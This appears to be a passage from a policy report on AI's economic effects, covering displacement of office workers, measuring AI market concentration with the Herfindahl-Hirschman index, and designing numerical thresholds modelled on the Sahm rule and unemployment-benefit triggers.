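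The best evidence about new work would be how long displaced office workers take to find jobs, and in which occupations. In normal times, 19 per cent of unemployed people from office, sales and professional jobs who find work move to another kind of occupation, such as care work or construction. A rise in that share while search times stayed short would support Briggs's view that the economy can absorb displaced workers. Search times of eight months or more, which the median American in the August survey expects for people displaced by AI, would support a more pessimistic view.

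A recession would be an even stronger test. If office employment fell sharply and stayed low after output recovered, economists who expect little disruption would have good reason to raise their estimates. A full recovery in office jobs would count against the idea that firms are waiting for a downturn to automate.

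## Market concentration: measuring it and saying when it is intolerable

A country could keep unemployment low while AI spreads and still come to rely on a handful of companies. People use "concentration" for three versions of this problem. The supply of AI is concentrated if only a few firms make the chips, run the data centres, train the models or sell the applications. An industry that uses AI, such as insurance, becomes more concentrated if its largest firms take customers from the rest. Ownership and influence are concentrated if a few people control important companies or can sway governments.

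Concentration can occur among AI developers, among the firms that buy from them, or in the ownership or control of a developer, and each can happen without the others. A thousand insurers might all buy from a single AI developer, or ten developers might compete to supply the only surviving insurer. Pension funds could own a dominant developer on behalf of 50 million people while its founder kept most of the votes. A definition of intolerable effects that refers only to "market concentration" leaves it unclear which of these cases would qualify.

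### Why the number of AI suppliers might fall

Training a frontier model is expensive, but using it to answer one more question costs very little. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and research showing that spending on computing for frontier models had roughly tripled each year. High fixed costs favour large suppliers. If a model costs $1 billion to train, a developer with 100 million customers must recover $10 from each, while one with 5 million must recover $200. The same model can also check code and plan holidays, so a developer can spread the cost over many industries.

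Scarce chips make it harder for new developers to enter the market. Nvidia supplied an estimated 98 per cent of graphics processors for data centres in early 2024. Data is another barrier because every conversation with a customer gives a developer corrections and preferences that rivals can't easily buy. Large technology companies also own stakes in the developers. Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024, and Amazon and Alphabet had invested in Anthropic. OpenAI insisted that investors in its October 2024 funding round, including Nvidia, not invest in its rivals. A summary of the same research, Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, warns that developers will have growing incentives to combine with suppliers of chips and data and with makers of consumer products.

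Customers may also find it hard to leave. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) explains that a business adapts its prompts, safeguards and automated workflows to one model and may have to redo that work for another, even if the two models score about the same on tests.

### Why suppliers still compete

So far, early leads have not lasted. In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had cut the cost of generating text by 92 per cent in under 20 months. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Elon Musk's xAI had one of the three top-ranked models within 17 months of its founding, which suggests that anyone with enough money could still enter the market.

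Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have increased the pressure since then. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) examines traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64 to 23 per cent of the text processed there. Their usage still grew nearly fortyfold, because the total grew more than a hundredfold. One startup, Lindy, reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

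But cheap alternatives don't win every customer. In mid-2025, OpenRouter's users sent about 80 per cent of their traffic to closed models, although open models achieved around 90 per cent of their performance at a fraction of the price. Taboga argues that customers choose closed models because they also value reliability, technical support and legal guarantees, and want to avoid switching.

Taboga concludes that open-weight models move profits to other parts of the AI industry rather than eliminating them. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, shares in Zhipu, a rival that mainly sells models, fell by 35.1 per cent. Shares in Alibaba, which also has a cloud business and millions of existing customers, fell by only 0.7 per cent. Other news moved markets that week, so this is weak evidence about causes. But if the conclusion is right, open models could prevent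 a monopoly in models while strengthening the companies that own the chips and data centres.

### How the Herfindahl-Hirschman index works

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared percentage shares of every firm in a market. If four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the index is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

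If the two smallest firms merge, the shares become 40, 30 and 30 per cent and the index rises to 3,400. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares, in this case 2 × 20 × 10 = 400. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. The merger reduces that number from 3.3 to 2.9.

Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. The government presumes a merger to be illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30 per cent of the market. The merger in the example meets the index test but narrowly misses the market-share test, since the new firm has exactly 30 per cent. The companies can still try to prove that their merger would do no harm.

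These levels appear to be in force. The guidelines date from December 2023. Ferguson (2025), in *Merger Guidelines*, told staff as chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that the guidelines would apply until the agencies revised them. Brown (2026), in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*, reported in January that the FTC was using them for mergers involving AI.

The 1,800 threshold is a policy choice that has changed before. The 2010 guidelines used 2,500, combined with a rise in the index of more than 200 points, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). A market of five equal firms scores 2,000, so it counts as highly concentrated now but did not in 2015.

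The merger test also doesn't apply when a firm grows by winning customers. Suppose the largest firm in the example grows from 40 to 60 per cent and the others shrink in proportion. The index rises to about 4,222, three times the increase from the merger, but there is no merger to review. This gap matters for AI because a developer with a much better model than its rivals could come to dominate a market this way.

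### What the shares are shares of

An assessor can calculate market shares from usage, revenue or computing power, and the leader may differ depending on the measure. In this invented market, developer D might lead in usage because its open-weight model is cheap, developer A in revenue because it charges businesses ten times as much per answer as D, and developer B in computing power because it is building data centres to train its next model.

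| Developer | Share of usage | Share of revenue | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| D | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| HHI | 2,800 | 3,400 | 3,650 |

Revenue is the best guide to which companies can charge high prices. Usage is a better guide to how many people would notice if a service failed, and computing power helps predict who can build the next frontier model.

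The choice makes a large difference. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (fragments of text) in mid-2025, compared with $0.23 for open ones. If those prices still applied, and all other OpenRouter traffic went to open models, the four American developers' 23 per cent of usage would bring in about 71 per cent of the revenue. The true figure is probably lower, since some newer open models, such as Kimi K3, cost much more than $0.23.

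Ties between companies also affect the index. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had 39 per cent of spending on generative AI, Microsoft had 30 per cent and Google had 7 per cent, but Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models. Counted separately, these three companies contribute 2,470 points to the index. Counting OpenAI and Microsoft as one supplier raises that to 4,810. Both figures are valid, because the two companies competed for customers but a fault in GPT-4 could have affected both.

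### The AI supply chain in 2026

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates the index for each layer of the supply chain and finds much more concentration among chip suppliers than among model developers. The figures in this table were the latest available in July 2026. The minimum index value for AI chips is the square of the leader's share.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
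| Frontier models, by usage on OpenRouter | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing, by revenue | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| AI chips | 86% (one firm) | at least 7,396 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

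By these figures, models and cloud computing fall below the US threshold for high concentration. But OpenRouter is a poor sample of the model market. Its customers can switch models easily, and its data leave out people who subscribe directly to a chatbot, so the true index for models is probably higher than 1,150.

Measured concentration is also much higher when models are grouped by country instead of by company. An index based on how many frontier models each organisation released was only about 490 in 2025. Grouping the same kind of data by country gives 5,539 for the first part of 2026, because nearly all the models came from the United States and China. A limit on any one company's share would not address this concentration by country.

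Revenue and spending are growing fast. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later, according to Taboga, and reached $115.8 billion in results published in November 2026, according to Xinhua. Net income that quarter was $65.3 billion, or 56 per cent of revenue. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October, according to a Bloomberg count described by The Next Web. That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, but few newcomers could raise a tenth of it.

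Developers are making similar bets. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times what it had been a year earlier, and that the company had about $895 billion in future spending commitments. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The commitments give Anthropic access to scarce computing power, but they also make its survival depend on rapid growth, and its suppliers would lose income if it failed.

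### Concentration in industries that use AI

AI could favour large firms in other industries for some of the same reasons. A big insurer can spread the cost of reorganising its claims department over more customers, and it has more past claims to use in adapting a model. Large American firms already use AI more than small ones. But a small firm that can't afford a legal department can now get some of the same help from a monthly AI subscription.

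*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect different kinds of AI to have different effects. In its model, firms' preferred size depends on how well their members coordinate, and greater competence doesn't change it if the firm's make-up stays the same. If that is right, software that wrote better letters wouldn't by itself favour large insurers, but software that helped managers coordinate many more people might. The paper presents this as a result about its model, not a forecast.

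Measuring such changes depends on where an assessor draws the boundaries of the market. Suppose ten towns of equal size each have one local insurer. Every town has an index of 10,000, while the national index is 1,000. A new company then uses AI to sell policies everywhere and wins half the customers in each town. The index falls to 5,000 in every town but rises to 2,750 nationally. People can now choose between two insurers instead of one, but an assessor who looked only at the national index would think competition had got worse.

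Akimitsu cites research showing that concentration in American product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally, and another study finding that the typical narrowly defined market became less concentrated between 1994 and 2019. A concentration index can rise because an efficient firm has won customers with a better product. None of this research isolates the effect of AI, so a threshold for industries that adopt AI would first need a baseline for each industry and evidence that AI caused the change.

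### Who owns the companies and who controls them

Market shares and shareholder lists don't show who makes a company's decisions. Under the structure in Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public, as Fortune described it, public investors have almost no control. A trust whose members are not allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly elects most of the board. On almost all other matters, the seven co-founders have 50.1 per cent of the vote through a single share, which they hold through a company. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and they can do this without losing that vote.

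If they keep their pledge, ownership will become less concentrated without changing who has control. Under Anthropic's structure, the founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The structure may even protect the public if the trust and the founders put safety ahead of profit. But if they didn't, outsiders would have few ways to overrule them, so a measure of concentrated power should count votes and rights to appoint directors as well as shares.

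Investments between companies make control still harder to trace. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) maps relationships among about 9,700 organisations, which software extracted from more than 13,000 public documents. The map can reveal circular financing, in which one company invests in a second, the second in a third, and the third in the first. This can make each company look more valuable than it is, and trouble at one can spread to the others. The map omits private deals and covers large developers best, because the search began with 36 of them. Ranking companies' power by their number of links would therefore be risky.

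### What competition authorities have done

Competition authorities began examining AI early. In January 2024, the FTC demanded information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. That July, American, British and EU authorities issued a joint statement on the risks from control of scarce inputs, the extension of existing market power into AI, and partnerships that might reduce competition. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority had identified similar risks in its own review. In September 2025, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the country's antimonopoly law after buying Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment.

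Merger law has been hard to apply to deals that are not formally mergers. In March 2024, Microsoft hired Inflection AI's co-founders and most of its staff, and paid $650 million for a licence. Korinek and Vipra call such deals "acquisitions-by-proxy", and Amazon and Google later made similar ones. In March 2025, Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it.

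Recent policy gives companies more room to argue for their deals. Under the second Trump administration, American authorities had settled at least 12 merger investigations by July 2026, mostly by having companies sell parts of their businesses, according to *Merger Control 2026* (Justus, Dunlop and colleagues, 2026). The EU's draft merger guidelines put more weight on efficiencies, innovation and investment, as lawyers explain in Law360's *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies*. Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul* reported that the final version was due by the end of 2026. AI companies could benefit because they can plausibly claim that a larger firm would train better models.

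None of these actions sets a level at which concentration in AI becomes intolerable. The American figure of 1,800 only helps to decide who has to prove what in a merger case. Treating it as a limit on frontier AI would be a mistake, because the markets for three of the world's most advanced technologies, including the machines that print chips, have been far above it for years.

### When concentration is more than a competition problem

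Competition law assumes that a government can repair the damage from market concentration by blocking a merger, fining a company or breaking it up. That assumption fails if the damage is done before anyone can act, if the government has no power over the supplier, or if the company is strong enough to prevent the remedy. Four possible harms meet these conditions to very different degrees.

#### High prices and exclusion

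A dominant supplier can overcharge its customers or refuse to sell to companies that compete with it. For example, a cloud company that owns part of a developer might give that developer the newest chips and make competing developers wait.

How far a rise in the price of AI spreads depends on AI's share of its buyers' total costs. If AI accounts for 20 per cent of an insurer's costs, a 50 per cent rise in the price of AI adds about 10 per cent to those costs. If it accounts for 1 per cent, the same rise adds half a per cent. So far the price of using models has mostly fallen. Nvidia's profits suggest much more pricing power in chips, though a temporary shortage may explain part of those profits.

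This harm is real but seems a weak candidate for an intolerable risk. One study that Akimitsu cites estimates that the average American firm's markup over its costs rose from 21 per cent in 1980 to 61 per cent some decades later. Many economists consider this increase a serious problem, but hardly anyone thinks it would have justified halting the technologies involved. Exclusion is more worrying, because it can remove the rivals that would otherwise bring prices down.

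#### Dependence on one supplier

A supply failure can do much more damage than a price rise. Gallium, a metal used in chips, is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a large price rise hardly matters, but a manufacturer without it can't make the chip. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, and it banned exports to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu concludes that the main threat from such bottlenecks is losing the input, and that competition authorities can do little about suppliers in other countries.

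The index is a poor measure of this harm because it does not measure how quickly a supplier's failure would take effect. If ASML stopped shipping its machines, chip factories could not expand, but existing data centres would keep running. If a large cloud company failed, thousands of services could stop within minutes, although cloud computing has one of the lowest scores in the table.

A company's direct market share can understate how many organisations depend on it. Suppose 40 of a country's 100 hospitals buy AI services from one company, and another 30 buy software from firms that rely on that company. Its direct share is 40 per cent, but its failure would affect 70 per cent of hospitals. If 50 of those 70 hospitals could switch to a backup within four hours, only the other 20 would be at serious risk.

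If a supplier fails, its competitors may not have enough capacity to take over its work. Suppose the supplier handled 40 per cent of a market, and its rivals were already using 85 per cent of their capacity. Their spare capacity would cover only about a quarter of the lost service. A small capacity shortage occurred in July 2026, when Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because demand for Kimi K3 exceeded what it could serve.

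Dependence could become intolerable if a single failure stopped hospitals, payments or emergency services for so long that people died. This is also the harm that most resembles those already in frontier AI frameworks, because it can be sudden and severe. Customers could keep a second supplier or a way of working without AI, and regulators could require this of essential services, so the remedy need not involve withholding a model.

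#### A lasting shift of income to a few owners

AI could move income from workers to the owners of chips, data centres and models. A falling labour share would be one sign of this, but the labour share doesn't measure who receives the money instead. The shift is less harmful if millions of people own the companies through their pensions than if a few thousand families own them.

AI companies' profits are still fairly small compared with whole economies. Nvidia's latest quarterly profit, multiplied by four, is about $261 billion, which is less than 1 per cent of US gross domestic product, and the company earns much of it abroad. Anthropic made an operating loss in the same period. A measure should cover the whole supply chain, because Taboga's argument implies that profits developers lose may go to cloud companies or chipmakers instead.

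A long-term shift of income from workers to dominant firms has some precedent. Research that Akimitsu cites links rising concentration in American industries to a falling labour share, as customers moved to a few highly profitable "superstar" firms. Taxes can redistribute such profits, so the shift would become intolerable mainly if it left many people poor and the firms became too powerful for governments to tax.

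#### Private power that governments cannot check

Korinek and Vipra consider what would happen if developers built AI that could do any cognitive work. The market for models would then include most of the economy, and whoever controlled them might gain more power than any company has had before. Market power can also turn into political power more gradually. A profitable company has the money and incentive to lobby, and favourable laws can then increase its profits.

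Governments still have considerable power over today's AI companies. China's regulator can investigate Nvidia, and American officials can decide where its chips go. But a government would lose some of that power if its tax office, army and courts all ran on one company's models and could not replace them for years. Officials might then hesitate to fine the company or enforce a law against it. The European Commission's code of practice mentions concentration of power but sets no limit on it.

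This is the strongest case for treating concentration as an intolerable risk, because a company that could block every remedy would make the harm permanent. It is also the most speculative of the four, because it depends on AI becoming much more capable, on one or a few companies staying ahead, and on governments failing to act while they still can.

### Whether the harms reinforce one another

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that several moderate harms could combine into a catastrophe. If AI increases unemployment and inequality, the resulting unrest may weaken the state. Rich people, who have the most influence, can protect themselves from much of the damage and so have less reason to fix it. Disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what to do. A weakened government may then fail to enforce its antitrust laws. This lets power become more concentrated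 and makes the next problem harder to solve.

Gradual change can also escape notice. A developer whose market share rises by three percentage points a year goes from 20 to 50 per cent in a decade, and its contribution to the index rises from 400 to 2,500. A threshold that limited only the yearly change could miss this rise, so a definition should also limit the level of concentration.

Bales claims only that this course of events is plausible enough to study, and deliberately focuses on ways AI might do harm. Other effects could counteract these harms. A dramatic accident might lead to stricter regulation that also limits monopolies, and governments could use AI to collect taxes or detect price-fixing. The history of the model market also gives reason for doubt, because OpenAI's large early lead attracted rivals instead of growing. Slow harms also leave more time for elections, lawsuits and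 new laws.

Sceptics of AI object that the technology will add too little to growth for concentration in this market to matter much. Korinek and Vipra accept that concentration will be "a footnote in economic history" if AI's contribution is as small as Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 per cent a year implies.

The argument that harms reinforce each other is more useful for deciding what to monitor than for setting a limit. Nobody can yet estimate how much worse two harms become when they occur together, so any allowance for this in a threshold would be a guess. But an assessor can check whether the same company appears under several headings. A supplier's high profits are a matter for competition law. If the supplier also runs most hospitals' systems and the government has no alternative to it, the case for treating it as a frontier risk is much stronger.

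### Putting each harm in measurable form

An overall index of market shares can't represent all four harms, so each needs its own measure. These are possible forms for the measures, with no levels set.

| Harm | What to measure | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| High prices and exclusion | The supplier's profit margin, and how often it refuses rivals an input that it sells to its own partners | Company accounts show margins; authorities can demand records of refusals |
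| Dependence on one supplier | The share of essential services that would stop for more than a set number of hours if the supplier failed | Cen and colleagues map some of the links, but the number of services and their backup times would need a survey |
| Income shifting to a few owners | Profits across the AI supply chain as a share of national income, and the part that goes to the richest households | Company accounts and tax records cover some of this, but few companies separate AI profits from the rest |
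| Power that governments cannot check | No accepted measure | Voting rights, lobbying budgets and the time a government would need to replace a supplier are partial signs |

Dependence on AI suppliers is the best candidate for a numerical threshold. Regulators could ask every hospital, bank and emergency service which AI suppliers it relies on, directly or through other companies, then test the answers by cutting off a supplier during a drill. This would measure the harm itself, whereas the HHI measures only market concentration, which may or may not lead to harm.

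Power is the hardest to measure, because the obvious tests can miss the most powerful companies. An assessor might record how often a company complies with orders that cost it money, but a company influential enough to stop regulators from issuing such orders would have no violations to record.

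## Turning a described harm into a number

Two honest assessors could read the same statistics and disagree about whether the economy had crossed the limit "AI must not raise unemployment by more than 2 per cent", even though it specifies a number. Writing a usable threshold requires seven choices.

| Choice | Example | What assessors could dispute if nobody settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | The unemployment rate | Whether people who have stopped looking for work count |
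| Population | People aged 22 to 64 whose last job was in an office | Whether a crisis among clerks matters if the national average is steady |
| Baseline | The same group's average rate in 2018–19 | Whether to compare with last year or with the time before ChatGPT |
| Size of change | 2 percentage points | Whether a "2 per cent" rise takes a rate of 5 per cent to 7 or to 5.1 |
| Time window | The latest three months, however long the rise took | Whether a rise spread over ten years counts |
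| Persistence | Six monthly readings in a row | Whether one bad month is enough |
| Confidence | 95 per cent confidence that the rise exceeds the limit | Who gets the benefit of the doubt when the data are unclear |

The choice of indicator matters, as the American jobs figures for November 2026 show. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs, yet unemployment fell to 4.0 per cent because the labour force shrank by 178,000. If those people had stayed and looked for work, the rate would have been about 4.1 per cent. The labour force shrank by 1 million over the year, and counting all of them as unemployed would give about 4.6 per cent, which is too pessimistic because some will have retired. A single month can also mislead. The economist Dean Baker, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026),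 said that job growth had averaged 47,000 over three months, which by most estimates is enough to keep unemployment steady while net immigration is near zero.

Like a limit on yearly growth in market share, a baseline that moves forward every year can miss a slow rise that adds up over several years. Raman and colleagues similarly warn that comparing a new AI model only with models already on the market could let the total risk grow quickly without any single release looking much worse than the last.

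The same choices apply to dependence on an AI supplier. The population could be every hospital in the country, weighted by beds. A drill that included all of them would have no sampling error, but it might not resemble a real failure.

### What nuclear and aviation regulators do

Safety regulators have set numerical limits on risk for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes several. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet flying 50 million hours a year would average one such failure every 20 years.

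British nuclear regulators set two levels for the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In many industries, operators must keep reducing a risk that falls between two such levels until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Two levels would also suit job loss, as would setting each limit according to how much it covers. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards of a rocket launch, then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. Likewise, a limit on displaced clerks should be lower than a limit on displaced office workers of every kind. The Dutch nuclear regulator also requires an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely.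 A similar rule would make sense for layoffs, because each worker tends to lose more when many lose their jobs at once.

Other parts of the practice fit job loss badly. Regulators limit the probability of a reactor accident because it is rare and sudden, but people lose jobs every month, so a threshold for job loss has to be set as an increase over the usual level. A reactor accident also involves one operator, whereas many models and thousands of employers contribute to job loss. Koessler and colleagues note that a threshold might count only harm that comes directly from an AI system, and they give displaced workers as an example of what this would exclude.

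Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds for AI in general better founded in principle than capability thresholds, but harder to apply because risk estimates are so unreliable. They recommend that companies use a risk threshold to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. For jobs, a regulator would set a limit on how many workers may suffer lasting harm and work backwards to the capabilities a model may have. But the harm from a given capability depends heavily on how firms respond, as in the call-centre example, so this calculation would not produce a single capability level.

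A slow harm has the advantage that governments can measure it as it grows, without relying entirely on a forecast. The margin of safety then has to allow for delay as well as for uncertainty:

margin = speed of the rise × (time to detect it + time to respond).

If unemployment in some group rises by 0.2 percentage points a month, and a government needs five months to confirm the rise and ten more to act, the rate will rise by another three points in the meantime. To keep the total rise within five points, the government has to start the process by the time the rise reaches two points.

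Raman and colleagues also advise leaving a margin by setting thresholds at about the "substantial" level of risk, before it becomes "severe". They prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds to waiting for better data, but they warn against treating every statistically significant effect as intolerable. With records of 10 million workers, an analyst could detect a rise in unemployment of 0.05 percentage points, which is only 5,000 people.

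Raman and colleagues offer two ways to handle uncertainty about AI capabilities, and the choice can change whether an effect counts as intolerable. Suppose the limit is a rise of 2 points, and the estimate is 1.5 points with a margin of error of 1 point either way. The best estimate is below the limit, but the upper end of the range, 2.5 points, is above it. Raman and colleagues would respond to such an overlap by collecting more data. That is sensible for a test that takes a month to repeat, but a government that relies on national unemployment figures may have to wait most of a year while the harm continues.

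None of this guidance supplies the number. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) questioned 166 experts in autumn 2024. The experts generally agreed that thresholds should be justified, enforceable and open to outside checking, but not on how to justify a particular threshold. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators mostly set thresholds by looking at the risks people already accept, copying other industries or weighing costs against benefits. Nuclear and aviation regulators set no limit on job losses that could be copied, which leaves the other two methods.

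### The Sahm rule

Economic policy already has triggers, which are outcome thresholds that somebody has tied in advance to a specified action. The economist Claudia Sahm designed one in 2019 to tell the US government when to start stimulus payments. It gives a signal when

latest three-month average unemployment rate − lowest such average in the previous 12 months ≥ 0.5 percentage points.

The Sahm rule signalled all nine American recessions since 1960 by their fourth month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024). But it signalled too early in 1959 and 1969, and in November 1976 it signalled a recession that did not happen.

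The Sahm rule also appears to have given a false alarm in July 2024. *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* (Sahm) shows the measure rising from 0.30 points in March to 0.53 in July. By April 2026, the committee that dates American recessions had not declared one for 2024 or 2025, according to *The Sahm Rule Explained*, a blog post by the data vendor DatasetIQ. Sahm had warned at the time that immigration and people moving in and out of the labour force could distort the signal (Fortune, 2024). New arrivals who are looking for work raise the unemployment rate even if nobody loses a job.

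Less rounding could have prevented the alarm in July 2024. The Wikipedia article *Sahm rule* describes an analyst who calculated the unemployment rate to more decimal places and got an indicator value of 0.49 for that month, just below the threshold. It also describes a version by the economists Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez that adds job vacancies. This version usually signals recessions earlier and works for those as far back as 1930.

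The Congressional Research Service notes that no theory explains why the Sahm rule's threshold, a 0.5-percentage-point rise in unemployment, works. The figure fits past recessions, in which a small rise in unemployment usually led to a larger one. An AI threshold can't be set this way because there are no past cases of mass displacement by AI to fit it to, so it is likely to give more false alarms or miss more real crises than the Sahm rule.

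### The triggers for extended unemployment benefits

Most American states pay unemployment benefit for up to 26 weeks, and a federal programme automatically adds more weeks when unemployment in a state is high. Bell, Hedin and colleagues set out the conditions for the extra weeks in *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely*. The insured unemployment rate is the share of workers covered by unemployment insurance who are claiming regular benefits.

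| Trigger | Condition | Extra benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Insured rate, all states | 13-week average of at least 5%, and at least 120% of the average for the same period in the previous two years | 13 weeks |
| Insured rate, optional | At least 6% | 13 weeks |
| Total unemployment rate, optional | Three-month average of at least 6.5%, and at least 110% of the rate in either of the previous two years | 13 weeks |
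| Total unemployment rate, higher level | At least 8%, with the same comparison | 20 weeks |

During the pandemic, extended benefits ended early in 33 states and territories because the insured unemployment rate, which is used to trigger them, leaves out people who have moved from regular benefits to an extension. In Minnesota, the rate fell to 4.80 per cent in late 2020, just below the trigger. Bell and colleagues calculate that it would have been 7.41 per cent if it had included people on extensions. More than 25,000 Minnesotans were receiving extended benefits when they stopped.

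Claims data also miss most unemployed people. In 2013, only 26 per cent of unemployed Americans received regular state benefits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extending Unemployment Compensation Benefits During Recessions*.

The comparison with previous years caused another failure, because after a long slump unemployment can be very high without being higher than it was two years earlier. The Congressional Research Service's *UI* reports that in 2011 and 2012, generally only states with the total-rate trigger or a three-year comparison could pay extended benefits, and that by late October 2013 no state qualified.

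These triggers can also be slow. Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber point out in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration* that national unemployment did not reach 6.5 per cent until October 2008, ten months into the Great Recession. They tested faster triggers based on the Sahm rule. The national version worked fairly well, but when they applied the rule to each state separately, unemployment often stayed level or fell after the signal. Part of the reason was that early state estimates are unreliable and later revised. An AI threshold for one region or occupation would have the same problem.

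A small change in the threshold can have large effects. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Congressional decisions after the Great Recession led to cutoffs of UI aid*, 7 states would still have offered extended unemployment benefits in 2016 if the benefits had ended when unemployment fell to 6 per cent, and 21 would have if the cut-off had been 5 per cent.

Automatic triggers did not clearly work better than politicians' judgement. In simulations of 2001 to 2015, Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found that Congress's one-off extensions of unemployment benefits reached people in weaker labour markets than automatic triggers of similar cost would have. But Congress let emergency benefits lapse seven times between 2002 and 2012, which automatic triggers would have prevented.

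### Sampling error and the cost of reducing it

Suppose a survey of 1,000 people in the labour force finds that 6 per cent are unemployed. A different random thousand would probably give a slightly different figure. The standard error measures the typical size of these chance differences:

√(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0075, or 0.75 percentage points.

A new sample of 1,000 the next month might show 7 per cent. Chance affects both months' figures, so the standard error of the change is about 1.1 points, which is larger than the one-point rise. Even if the true rate had not changed, the second figure would be at least a point higher than the first about one time in six.

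Averaging several months reduces the error but delays the signal. The third column below compares the average with that of an earlier period of the same length, using the usual 95 per cent test. The last column assumes that unemployment jumps by two percentage points and stays there.

| Months averaged | Standard error of the average | Smallest rise distinguishable from chance | When the average has risen by one point |
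|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 points | 2.1 points | Month 1 |
| 3 | 0.43 points | 1.2 points | Month 2 |
| 6 | 0.31 points | 0.85 points | Month 3 |
| 12 | 0.22 points | 0.6 points | Month 6 |

With five months on each side, a measured rise of one point would pass the test. But a true rise of one point will often look smaller in a sample, so an assessor would need about ten months to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it.

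Averaging reduces error less in real surveys. The survey behind the US unemployment rate interviews each household for four months in a row, so successive months include some of the same people. If the results for any two of three months have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the three-month average is 0.61 points, compared with 0.43 if the months were independent.

A larger sample reduces the error without causing delay, but halving the error takes four times as many people. Testing many groups makes false alarms more common. A regulator who checks 20 occupations every month, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each, should expect about one a month.

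### An illustration with two levels

The following example combines these choices into a threshold, using invented figures that are not a recommendation. In an imaginary country of 30 million workers, 6 million work in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and 6 million in the least exposed fifth. In normal times, unemployment is 3 per cent in the most exposed group, which is mostly office workers, and 5 per cent in the least exposed group, which includes builders and waiters. The gap, measured as the first rate minus the second, is −2 percentage points.

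| Choice | Warning level | Intolerable level |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Unemployment in the most exposed fifth minus unemployment in the least exposed fifth | The same, plus a check on earnings |
| Population | People aged 22 to 64, grouped by their last job | The same |
| Baseline | The average gap in 2018–19, never updated | The same |
| Size of change | A rise of 1 point | A rise of 3 points |
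| Time window | The latest three months, however long the rise took | The same |
| Persistence | Three monthly readings in a row | Six monthly readings in a row |
| Confidence | The best estimate is enough | 95 per cent confidence that the rise exceeds 3 points |

The survey includes 10,000 people from each group every month. The standard error of the change in the gap, adjusted for repeat interviews, is about 0.24 points, so the estimate must reach about 3.4 points to meet the confidence rule for the intolerable level.

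The earnings check uses tax records. It covers people who lost a job in an exposed occupation a year earlier and have since found another, and compares their pay with that of similar workers who kept their jobs. The shortfall must be at least 10 percentage points larger than it was in 2018–19. A fixed limit would not work, because many laid-off workers take a large pay cut even in good times.

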